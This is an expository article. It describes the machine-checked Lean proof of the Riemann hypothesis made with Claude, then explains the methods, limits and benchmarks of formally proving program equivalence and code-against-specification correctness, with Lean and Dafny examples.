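Alpöge posted a four-page note and a 14-part archive on his website. The archive held 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, or about 99 lines per file, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one file contained any comments.

The note sketches the idea. In 1969, Sergei Stepanov proved a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. His method depends on multiplicity, which means that a function vanishes several times over at one point. Multiplicity is detected by differentiating, but whole numbers cannot be differentiated. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's description of a substitute, a chain of "theta lifts", which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested the length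 of the chain, which needs √X lifts for a weighted count of primes up to X.

In a footnote, Alpöge wrote that he was not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument, and that his description of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". He said that the Lean code should settle any doubt, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. He also wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Many outlets repeated that figure, but on 23 November he said it was a joke and apologized, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

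### The checks, in order

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* applies them to this proof. Alpöge had used Mathlib's definition instead of writing his own, which answered the first question.

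Dozens of people compiled the code over the first weekend. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT who kept a public log of his checks, found that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors. A full build takes about 21 hours on a powerful rented machine, according to ITHome.

**Matching the statement.** The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was 98 or 99 percent certain on the day of the announcement that the proof was correct, but he cautioned that one has to make sure Lean is proving the intended statement. Sutherland confirmed that the proved theorem matched Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` using a comparison function in con-leche, one of the checkers with a soundness proof. Xataka reports that comparator, an independent tool, gave the same answer.

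Sutherland found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no axiom asserting the Riemann hypothesis was hidden in the proof. The comparison with Mathlib's statement had already ruled out an extra assumption in the theorem itself.

The verifiers exported the proof to a file that contains no code to run. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, Sutherland also rebuilt the project on a machine with no network connection and got an identical file, more than 61.5 billion bytes long.

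TecnoAndroid reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, compiled the modules, listed the axioms and ran the nanoda kernel himself. The table combines his result with those of Sutherland and the Lean and Mathlib communities.

| Checker | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| nanoda | Sutherland | accepted the full export in 27 min 42 s, on 80 threads |
| nanoda | Rubinstein | accepted all 1,484,729 declarations |
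| con-leche | Sutherland | accepted the full export in 3 min 15 s |
| con-ron | Lean and Mathlib communities | accepted the export |
| lean4lean | Sutherland | accepted every module, five of them only after he raised a limit on computation steps |
| Lean's kernel | Sutherland | accepted every module; a run on the full export was unfinished on 22 November |

On 21 November, the communities certified in a joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct" (quoted in Mint, 2026). The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the joint statement.

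According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs. That nearly happened in July, when the Collatz disproof got past two kernels, though one of them was out of date. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past five kernels, two of which have soundness proofs. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance of something being amiss was approximately zero.

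### What the certificate covers

The joint statement certifies the classical hypothesis, about the zeta function alone. Alpöge also proved a generalized version for Dirichlet L-functions, which modify the zeta sum by giving each term a coefficient that repeats in a fixed pattern. One of them is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

The function's nth coefficient depends on the remainder when n is divided by 4. The zeta function contains information about the primes as a whole, while this function helps compare the primes that leave remainder 1 with those that leave remainder 3.

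Sutherland's log is the evidence for the generalized version. It covers every modulus (the 4 in this example) and every allowed pattern of coefficients, and the comparison tools matched all five main theorems to their intended statements, as *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports. Neither the log nor the joint statement covers the many wider families of L-functions that number theorists study, though readers can easily assume otherwise from a headline that the "generalized Riemann hypothesis" is proved.

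On 29 November, the organization Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of certain number fields. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check the next day confirmed that the code builds and that it depends on exactly the three extra axioms Axiom Math had declared. The extension remains conditional, as the first Lean proof about unit distances was, until someone confirms that those axioms match the published theorems they stand for.

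### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers in a project called rh-trim found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original code. The rest builds tools, including a good deal of established mathematics that Mathlib lacked. Deleting the code that the main theorems did not use would have removed only about 8% of the total, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

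On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines of code, with explanations and a reading guide. The other has about 76,000 and was written to be as short as possible. Claude wrote all the code and documentation under human direction. According to ITHome, Sernau said that part of the method was to expand the definitions until the proof was one long, flat derivation, simplify that, and then pack it up again. This exposes repetition that can't be seen when each file is treated separately. Some parts needed new mathematics, including an argument that avoids everything to do with Vandiver's conjecture, a separate question in number theory.

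Both versions prove the same five main theorems. Sernau's team checked them with Lean's kernel, comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. Rubinstein finished his own check of the compact version on 26 November and found no errors, and Sutherland's checks also succeeded. Many more people can now repeat the check, because an ordinary 12-core computer with 24 GB of memory can build the new project in one to two hours if it already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. However, no mathematician had read even the compact version all the way through when it came out.

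### Correct but not understood

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" and added that no human understood it yet. Some of his colleagues considered this a serious failing. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that this proof doesn't answer it at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects these and other reactions.

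Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London gave a more practical reason to want an explanation, which is that people who understand a proof can build on it, open new areas and make further conjectures. He expects that mathematicians working together could shorten the argument to under 10,000 pages, perhaps under 1,000, as Head Topics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports.

Rubinstein has set out the core argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. These requirements are in tension, because a nonzero whole number divisible by 1,000 cannot be smaller than 1,000, and that tension eventually leads to the exponent 1/2. His draft of 22 November, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two other accounts, of 1,155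 and 1,687 pages, go through the argument in detail, but AI did much of the writing and nobody has reviewed either in full.

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a proof like this would convince nobody. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used it in their own work, not because somebody has written out every logical step. Mistakes tend to surface along the way. They were arguing against the formal verification of programs, because they thought machine-made proofs about programs would be so long and dull that nobody would read them, which would leave no good reason to trust them.

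The Riemann case is evidence against the view that people must read a proof before they trust a theorem. Specialists accepted the theorem within a day, although nobody had read the proof. The social process focused on definitions and kernels. People argued over the value of ζ(1), wrote competing kernels, found and fixed flaws in them, and repeated each other's runs. Definitions and kernels are short enough for people to study closely, and the same kernel checks every other Lean proof.

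Reading is also an unreliable way to check very long proofs. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* would say only that they were 99% sure it was correct, and Hales turned to a formal proof, which took until 2014. Buzzard complained in Vice's 2019 article *Number Theorist Fears All Published Math Is Wrong* that mathematicians often accept a result because the "elders" of the field vouch for it. He believed that no one, alive or dead, knew every detail of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

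De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were more nearly right about what readers do with a proof once they believe it. They wrote that an unreadable proof cannot be generalized or connected to other subjects. AI has changed even this a little, since Sernau's team and Claude simplified the Riemann proof within five days, before any mathematician had read it. But the simpler proof did not give mathematicians the understanding that Saha and Radziwiłł were asking for.

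A second proof attempt, released on the same day, has no Lean version, so other mathematicians will have to read it to establish whether it is correct. Alessandro Masullo worked on the draft for twelve years without AI and can presumably explain it. It runs to more than 900 pages. Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission.

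The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for the hypothesis as one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, also relies on readers. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Acceptance by a kernel meets none of these conditions, and the institute still listed the problem as unsolved after the joint statement. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing Its $1* (2026).

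## Proving that two programs behave the same

Language models claim equivalence most often about programs, the subject of the proofs that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued against. A model rewrites a function to run faster or translates it from Python to Rust, then reports that the new version behaves exactly like the old one. Programming languages are already exact, so this claim needs less translation than a sentence of mathematics does. But someone still has to decide which differences in behavior count and how to represent each program in a logic.

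### Which differences count

Under the usual definition, two programs are functionally equivalent when they return the same output on every possible input. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (Ravuri and Amarasinghe, 2025) adopts this definition, which leaves several details open. The string and memory examples in this table come from *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025).

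| Detail to fix | How two versions can differ |
|---|---|
| Permitted inputs (preconditions) | A loop checks a character of a string before checking that its position is in range, so it can read past the end. With the checks swapped it cannot. If callers always start inside the string, the two loops agree. |
| Termination | One version returns an answer where the other runs forever. |
| Side effects | Both versions return 0 when memory runs out, but one has already changed a stored size. |
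| Overflow | In 8-bit arithmetic, averaging 200 and 100 by adding first gives 22, because 300 wraps round to 44. Another formula gives 150. |
| Rounding | In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. |

A definition of equivalence can easily mishandle termination. Sistla and colleagues compare the final values of variables under the common assumption that both programs finish normally. Taken literally, this definition makes a program that never finishes equivalent to every other program, just as a theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true whatever it concludes.

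### A faster sort that changes the answer

Suppose a model replaces insertion sort with something faster. The lists here contain records, each with a number as its key and a name:

```lean
def slowSort (l : List (ℕ × String)) : List (ℕ × String) :=
  l.insertionSort (fun a b => a.1 ≤ b.1)

def fastSort (l : List (ℕ × String)) : List (ℕ × String) :=
  l.reverse.mergeSort (fun a b => a.1 ≤ b.1)

#eval slowSort [(2, "Ana"), (2, "Ben"), (1, "Cy")]
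-- [(1, "Cy"), (2, "Ana"), (2, "Ben")]
#eval fastSort [(2, "Ana"), (2, "Ben"), (1, "Cy")]
-- [(1, "Cy"), (2, "Ben"), (2, "Ana")]
```

`a.1` is the key of record `a`, so both functions sort by key. Insertion sort is stable, so it keeps records with equal keys in their original order. `fastSort` reverses the list before sorting it, so Ben ends up before Ana, and this one example is enough to refute the claim that the two functions are equivalent. Heapsort, a standard unstable method, also puts Ben before Ana when sorting this list.

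On plain lists of numbers, the same two methods are equivalent. Each returns its input rearranged into increasing order, and a list of numbers has only one such rearrangement, because swapping two equal numbers changes nothing. To prove the equivalence formally, one proves that each method's output is in order and is a rearrangement of its input.

Insertion sort and merge sort differ in running time whether they sort numbers or records. On a million items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250 billion comparisons and merge sort at most 20 million. A proof that two programs compute the same function doesn't show which is faster, so a claim that one is "equivalent and faster" needs separate evidence of its speed.

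If the order of ties doesn't matter, requiring equal outputs is too strict. The claim should instead be that both functions return the same records sorted by key, with ties in any order. Ravuri and Amarasinghe exclude such tasks from their study because their method assumes one correct output for each input.

### Why no algorithm decides every case

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. It follows that no algorithm can determine, for every pair of programs, whether they are equivalent. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P, discards the result and returns 0. Q is equivalent to the one-line program `return 0` exactly when P finishes, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also decide whether P finishes.

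Equivalence is undecidable even for programs that always finish. Given a program P, let f(n) run P for n steps and return 1 if P has finished by then, or 0 if it hasn't. This function always finishes, and it is equivalent to `return 0` exactly when P never finishes. An algorithm that decided equivalence would therefore also solve the halting problem.

Deciding whether two programs behave the same can be very hard even when they are short. For example, a function could take a whole number x from 2,657 up and test whether the number of primes below x lies within Schoenfeld's error bound. Simplifying that function to `return true` is correct if and only if the Riemann hypothesis holds.

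If the programs always finish and the inputs have a fixed size, a checker can in principle try every input, but two 64-bit numbers already have 2¹²⁸ combinations. No known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Sistla and colleagues point out that using a language model does not make the general problem decidable. A checker therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown", for cases where it can prove neither equivalence nor a difference.

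### How often models are right without proof

Good models do very well when asked only whether a short program is still equivalent to the original after small edits. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) applied one to five automatic edits, such as renaming a variable or swapping plus and minus, to 418 introductory Python programs. On 4,500 pairs, accuracy ranged from 55.5% for GPT-4.1-nano to 99.7% for Qwen3-235B. GPT-4.1-nano answered "not equivalent" for most pairs, so it was right on 99% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 12% of the equivalent ones.

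A model can also give a correct verdict with a poor understanding of the code. Mistral Small gave the right verdict 94.7% of the time, but when Saghatchian and colleagues asked it which edit had changed the behaviour, it was right only 54.4% of the time.

Equivalence is harder to judge when different people wrote the two programs. *EquiBench* (2025) collected 2,400 pairs of programs, some of them independently written. Sun, Uchôa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, built a larger set from C++, Java and Python solutions submitted to programming competitions. OpenAI's o4-mini correctly classified 80% to 85% of the equivalent pairs and 83% to 93% of the non-equivalent pairs, depending on the languages. On the hardest problems, it accepted 54% of the equivalent pairs as equivalent, along with 33% of the non-equivalent ones. When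 Sun and colleagues asked o4-mini three times about each of 900 pairs, its verdict changed on 18% of them.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash were also tested on 81 pairs that o4-mini kept getting wrong, and all three models got 24 of them wrong. A step-by-step prompt fixed nine of o4-mini's 81 errors. Of the remaining 72, 17 were faults in the labels, which treated any program that passed its tests as correct. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the best current models probably make fewer mistakes.

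### What tests can miss

The simplest check is to run both programs on many inputs and compare the outputs. If the programs disagree on a fraction δ of the inputs, the chance that m random tests all miss the difference is

(1 − δ)^m.

If two programs disagree on 1% of inputs, 300 random tests have about a 5% chance of missing every disagreement. If they disagree on a single 64-bit input, a billion random tests will almost certainly miss it. These estimates assume that the tests are drawn independently and at random from the inputs that matter. A model that writes its own tests may overlook the same edge cases it overlooked in the program.

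Tests can still remove many mistakes. Ravuri and Amarasinghe generate many programs for one task, group those that give identical outputs on model-written tests, and return a program only if its group is large enough. On one benchmark, this cut the error rate of the returned answers from about 65% to 2%. A stricter threshold cut it to zero, but the system then answered only 15.6% of the prompts. The mistakes that remained at the looser threshold came from misreading the task, which all the programs in a large group can do in the same way.

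Weak tests are much less useful. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) re-examined a public collection of machine-generated programs for graphics processors that had all passed the tests of the system that produced them. It found that 39.5% of them had faults that rounding could not explain. Typical faults in such programs include giving different answers on different runs and failing on a different input size.

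### Solvers that return a counterexample

A solver can cover every input of a fixed size without running the programs on each one:

1. Express each program as a formula that relates its input bits to its output bits.
2. Add the condition that the two programs receive the same permitted input and produce different outputs.
3. Ask a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values satisfying a formula, to satisfy all of this at once.
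4. If it finds such values, they are a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the programs are equivalent. If it runs out of time, the result is unknown.

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic works this way. Here it compares two methods of averaging a pair of 8-bit numbers:

```lean
example (a b : BitVec 8) :
    (a + b) >>> 1 = (a &&& b) + ((a ^^^ b) >>> 1) := by
  bv_decide   -- fails and reports a counterexample
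```

`>>> 1` halves a number, rounding down. `&&&` keeps the bits that are 1 in both a and b, and `^^^` keeps the bits where they differ. The formula on the right never computes the full sum, so it cannot overflow. The two sides give different results when a + b exceeds 255, as with 200 and 100.

If every caller passes numbers below 128, the claim is true, and the same tactic proves it:

```lean
example (a b : BitVec 8) (ha : a < 128#8) (hb : b < 128#8) :
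    (a + b) >>> 1 = (a &&& b) + ((a ^^^ b) >>> 1) := by
  bv_decide
```

Loops are the main difficulty. A solver can handle a loop by writing out its body a fixed number of times, but then the result covers only runs that repeat the loop at most that many times.

### Proof by induction

To cover lists of any length, a person or a model usually has to write a proof. A common rewrite replaces a recursive sum with one that keeps a running total, which needs less memory:

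```lean
def total : List ℕ → ℕ
  | [] => 0
  | x :: xs => x + total xs

def runningTotal (acc : ℕ) : List ℕ → ℕ
  | [] => acc
  | x :: xs => runningTotal (acc + x) xs

theorem runningTotal_eq (acc : ℕ) (l : List ℕ) :
    runningTotal acc l = acc + total l := by
  induction l generalizing acc with
  | nil => simp [runningTotal, total]
  | cons x xs ih =>
    simp only [runningTotal, total, ih]
    omega
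```

`x :: xs` is a list with first element x and remaining elements xs. The goal is to prove that `runningTotal 0 l` equals `total l`, but direct induction fails because the running total is no longer 0 after one step. The theorem therefore covers every starting value `acc`. Finding this more general statement is the creative part of the proof. `simp only` then unfolds both functions and applies the induction hypothesis `ih`, and `omega` finishes the arithmetic.

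The theorem would be false for floating-point numbers. On the list 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, `total` adds from the right and gives 0.6, while `runningTotal` adds from the left and gives 0.6000000000000001.

Software can set up some of these proofs automatically. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a tool that translates the original and refactored versions of a Rust program into Rocq, then generates the theorem that both give the same results for all inputs. Rocq checks the theorem without help from the user.

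One can also prove a transformation correct once, for every program it might change. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler* (2026) does this for one stage of CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. A language model, with some human guidance, produced the proof of about 6,000 lines in days. Experts had spent months on a closely related proof, which the model could use as a pattern.

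### Comparing two circuits

Chip designers have long relied on equivalence checking. They describe a circuit at the register-transfer level (RTL) in a language such as Verilog, and software turns the description into a netlist, a network of logic gates. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) lists comparing the RTL description with the netlist as an ordinary step in chip verification.

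The standard method joins both designs into one circuit, called a miter. The miter feeds the same inputs to each design and compares each pair of outputs with a gate that gives 1 when they match. Further gates combine these results into a single signal, which is 1 only if every pair matches. A SAT solver then looks for an input that makes the signal 0.

This is enough for circuits without memory. Other circuits store values from one clock cycle to the next, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs. Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues (2025) handle these by induction in *NotSoTiny*. They check that both designs agree after a reset, then assume agreement at one cycle and prove it for the next, up to 30 cycles. They warn that the check can miss bugs that appear only after a longer run. For example, a check that covered only 30 cycles would pass a design that omits a signal due after 1,000.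 The inductive check can also accept designs that reset differently if they soon behave alike.

One benchmark contains 1,114 tasks, each of which removes a module from a real chip design and asks a model to rewrite it from the surrounding code. For three models, 95% to 97% of the code that compiled also passed the projects' own tests. But the best of 11 models, Qwen3-Coder, wrote valid code 86.8% of the time and produced a module provably equivalent to the original only 23.4% of the time. Much of this gap is due to weak tests. The median project's tests reached about 67% of the code and contained only one assertion, a statement that checks whether an output is right.

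A module that isn't proved equivalent may still be correct. When Ghorab and colleagues ran their script on pairs of identical reference modules, only 1,114 of 3,062 passed, and they discarded the rest. The 11 models tested all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models would probably score higher.

*RTLREX* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction. A language model recovers a readable RTL description from a netlist or a complete table of inputs and outputs. Separate software then returns "equivalent", "not equivalent" or "unknown". Tang and colleagues criticize an earlier tool, WolFEx, because its published version can report success when the time limit passes without a counterexample.

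Multiplication is especially hard for SAT solvers, so RTLREX also uses algebra. For example, a half adder adds two bits a and b. Its sum bit is 1 when they differ and its carry bit is 1 when both are 1, so the sum bit plus twice the carry bit should equal a + b. Lean can check all four cases:

```lean
example : ∀ a b : Bool,
    (a != b).toNat + 2 * (a && b).toNat = a.toNat + b.toNat := by decide
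```

RTLREX applies small identities like this one across a large circuit until the difference between the two designs reduces to zero. It can also prove equivalence through an intermediate circuit. For a netlist with 830 input bits that computes a sum of 13 products, RTLREX built a version with a clearer adder. It proved this version equivalent to the netlist with a SAT-based check and to the recovered RTL with algebra, then combined the two proofs to show that the netlist and the RTL are equivalent.

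This produced proofs for all 30 netlists from a 2022 contest, while direct comparison proved only 15. RTLREX, using GPT-5.6 Sol, also recovered a correct circuit for each of 100 input-output tables. Without the specialized tools, the same model recovered 81. In 17 of its 19 failures, the unaided model produced nothing within ten minutes, and only one of its circuits was shown to be wrong. The tables have at most 16 input bits, so Tang and colleagues tested every input, which here amounts to a proof.

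### Checking a model's explanation

Sistla and colleagues check whether facts about the code support a model's verdict. An agent reads the relevant code and outputs a verdict on whether two versions are equivalent. A second model call describes both versions as a list of simple facts, such as "variable d gets its value on line 6" and "line 6 runs only if c is true". A logic engine then tests whether every variable of interest in one version has an equivalent in the other.

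The engine has no information about what a function does, so it treats functions with different names as different. This revealed the agent's assumption that `has_value()` is always the opposite of `IsEmpty()`, which was false in that codebase. The facts about which lines run under which conditions also exposed the swapped string checks and the early change to the stored size.

The agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, was wrong about eight of 20 program pairs, and the engine caught six of those errors. The engine also rejected three correct answers, one of them because a `switch` statement had become a chain of `if` statements. All three of the engine's "equivalent" verdicts were right, but only 12 of its 17 "not equivalent" verdicts were. Twenty hand-picked examples are too few to give reliable rates.

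The weak point is the list of facts, because a model writes it and nothing in the system checks it against the code. If the model misreads a line, the engine may reach a conclusion that follows from the list but is wrong about the actual programs.

### GPU programs and their formal models

Language models now write many programs for graphics processors (GPUs), which run thousands of threads at once. Programmers call these programs kernels, which are unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel. In a typical task, the model receives a short reference program in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and must write a fast equivalent in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPUs.

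Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2025), in *ProofWright*, verify such programs in four steps:

1. Conventional software, with no language model involved, translates the PyTorch program into Rocq definitions.
2. An agent writes a Rocq description of the CUDA program and proves it equal to those definitions.
3. A language model turns the description into annotations on the CUDA code, stating what each output should be.
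4. VerCors, a solver-based tool, checks the code against the annotations. It also checks that threads never access memory they shouldn't or interfere with each other's writes.

On 100 benchmark problems, ProofWright proved 74 GPU programs safe in their use of memory and threads, and 14 fully equivalent to the reference. In all 14, each thread computes one output on its own. ProofWright could not prove equivalence for programs in which threads combine their results, for example to add up a long list. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute 17 of the 26 safety failures to an unstable solver, which can reject a correct program after a harmless change in wording.

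These proofs concern formal models of the programs, and a model can differ from the code that runs. ProofWright's Rocq library represents the entries of an array as integers, while the GPU uses floating-point numbers. The agent proves, for instance, that (x + |x|)/2 equals ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0. This is true for integers, but a floating-point sum can overflow even when the answer is small enough to store:

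```lean
#eval ((1e308 : Float) + (1e308 : Float).abs) / 2   -- inf
```

The right answer is 10³⁰⁸, which is also the input.

Step 3 adds another risk, since no software checks that the annotations mean the same as the Rocq description. In the paper's ReLU example, the CUDA code as printed computes x + |x|/2 instead of (x + |x|)/2, which for x = 4 gives 6 instead of 4. The annotation contains the same incorrect formula, so the code satisfies it, and the Rocq proof is valid because it is about the correct formula. Every automatic check could therefore pass even though the program is wrong. The error may be only a misprint, and Chatterjee and colleagues say they compared the annotations with the Rocq definitions by hand.

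Two later systems narrow the gap. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) translates PyTorch and a limited part of CUDA into Lean with fixed translators, not a language model. It proves equivalence for floating-point values under explicit assumptions, and finds errors in GPU programs that had passed both ordinary tests and methods based on real-number or integer arithmetic.

*LARK* (Constantinides, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) covers more realistic programs but still treats arithmetic as exact. Agents split a large GPU program into segments, Lean checks the split, and the agents then prove that each segment matches its part of the PyTorch program. LARK verified nine of ten programs sampled from widely used software for serving language models, and found a new bug in the tenth that could let threads interfere with each other. People still have to check the Lean definition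 of each basic operation, but only once, before any code is generated.

Exact arithmetic is a reasonable choice for many of these programs. GPUs add long lists in parallel, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, so requiring identical floating-point results would rule out most of the faster versions. But a proof in exact arithmetic doesn't bound the rounding error. Anyone who also needs accuracy has to state a tolerance and prove that the program stays within it.

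The gap between a program and its formal model matters much less for counterexamples than for proofs of equivalence. If a solver reports an input on which two programs differ, anyone can check the result by running the real programs on that input. A proof of equivalence can't be checked this way, so it is only as reliable as the translation of the programs into the formal model. Testing the translation partly addresses this problem, and ProofWright's library includes more than 200 tests that compare its definitions with PyTorch.

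## Proving that code meets a specification

An equivalence proof needs a second program to compare against, and often there isn't one. When a model writes a new function, the claim to check is usually only that "this code is correct". To check it formally, someone has to write a specification, which is a formal statement of what the function must do. A proof that the code meets the specification covers only what the specification requires.

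### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true of the inputs, and the postcondition is what must then be true of the output. Here is a factorial function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
function Fact(n: nat): nat {
  if n == 0 then 1 else n * Fact(n - 1)
}

method Factorial(n: int) returns (r: int)
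  requires n >= 0
  ensures r == Fact(n)
{
  r := 1;
  var i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant 0 <= i <= n
    invariant r == Fact(i)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    r := i * r;
  }
}
```

The precondition follows `requires`, and the postcondition follows `ensures`. `Fact` defines the factorial mathematically, and `Factorial` computes it with a loop. Because of the precondition, Dafny rejects any call to `Factorial` unless it can prove that the argument is not negative.

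To check the method, Dafny turns it into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver, which is like a SAT solver but also handles arithmetic. The solver cannot follow a loop for an unlimited number of rounds, so the author supplies invariants, statements that hold before and after every round. The solver then has to prove three things:

1. The invariants hold at the start. Here i is 0 and r is 1, which is 0 factorial.
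2. Each round preserves them. If r is i factorial, multiplying it by i + 1 gives the factorial of i + 1.
3. When the loop stops, they imply the postcondition. At that point i equals n, so r is n factorial.

Dafny also checks that the loop does stop, which it does here because n − i shrinks every round.

In Lean, a precondition can be an extra argument:

```lean
def first (l : List ℕ) (h : l ≠ []) : ℕ := l.head h
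```

Any code that calls `first` has to supply a proof `h` that the list is not empty. Postconditions are ordinary theorems about the function, and the kernel checks their proofs. Dafny requires less work from the author when the solver succeeds, but the user has to trust the solver, which may never return a result. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), a programmer's blog post, describes solvers that run for hours on F\*, a language that works similarly to Dafny.

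### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose a model claims to have written a sorting function, and the specification requires only that the output is in increasing order. This function meets it:

```lean
def emptySort (_l : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

example (l : List ℕ) : (emptySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

`Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each element is less than or equal to every element after it. An empty list has no elements out of order, so the proof is valid. The specification is too weak, though it is true of every real sorting function.

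Some obvious repairs are still too weak. If the output must also have the same length as the input, a function can return a list of zeros. If it must contain the same values, a function can drop duplicates and turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2]. The missing condition is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with every value appearing as often as before. Lean calls this `Perm`, and `emptySort` fails it:

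```lean
example : ¬ ∀ l : List ℕ, (emptySort l).Perm l := by
  intro h
  exact absurd (h [1]).length_eq (by decide)
```

Rearranging a list never changes its length, but `emptySort` turns a list of length 1 into one of length 0. The new condition is not enough by itself either, because a function that returns its input unchanged meets it. Together, the two conditions allow exactly one output for each list of numbers.

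### Requiring both directions

It's easy to spot a weak specification for sorting, but harder for an unfamiliar algorithm. Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025), in *VeriEquivBench*, propose an automatic test that needs no reference specification. Write P(x) for the precondition, Q(x, y) for the postcondition and f for the program. Dafny has to prove two statements:

- The code meets the specification: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)).
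- The specification allows no other output: if P(x) and Q(x, y), then y = f(x).

A program and its specification receive what Zeng and colleagues call the equivalence score only if Dafny proves both statements. To check the second statement, a script has Dafny assume that an arbitrary value satisfies the postcondition and prove that the value equals the program's output.

One of their examples is a function that returns the larger of a and b, with the postcondition that the result is at least a. The natural repair is to require that it is also at least b, but Lean can refute the claim that this is enough:

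```lean
example : ¬ ∀ a b y : ℕ, a ≤ y → b ≤ y → y = max a b := by
  intro h
  have h2 := h 1 1 2 (by decide) (by decide)
  omega

example (a b y : ℕ) (ha : a ≤ y) (hb : b ≤ y) (h : y = a ∨ y = b) :
    y = max a b := by omega
```

When a and b are both 1, y = 2 satisfies both bounds but is not the maximum. The second example adds the condition that y is a or b, which leaves only the maximum.

Many published specifications fail this test. Zeng and colleagues examined 50 expert-written Dafny programs and found faulty specifications or faulty code in 14, only five of which an earlier review had caught. They repaired eight. Across three older benchmarks, 76%, 61% and 43% of programs earned the score, though the lowest-scoring benchmark was not designed to have complete specifications. Some failures may also be due to the solver, since Dafny can fail to prove a true statement.

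The score does not show that the program does what the user asked, because a model can pass by writing a program for an easier problem and a specification that matches it exactly. When Zeng and colleagues tested 2025 models on newly composed problems, GPT-5 did best, with matching code and specifications for 2.65% of the problems, but these often solved a simplified version of the task. The full method therefore translates the specification back into English for the user to confirm, which has the same weaknesses as back-translating a theorem. A specification that copies the program would also pass, so when Zeng and colleagues had a model write specifications from problem descriptions, they banned recursive definitions that could give away the implementation.

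### When several answers are right

Requiring that no other output be allowed is too strong for some tasks. For example, a search function may have to return the position of a given value in a sorted list. If the value is 5 and the list is 5, 5, 8, either of the first two positions is correct. A good specification therefore allows both, and every program that returns one of them fails the equivalence test. The same problem arises when sorting records if ties can come in any order, finding a shortest route when several are equally short, or compressing a file, which can usually be encoded in many valid ways.

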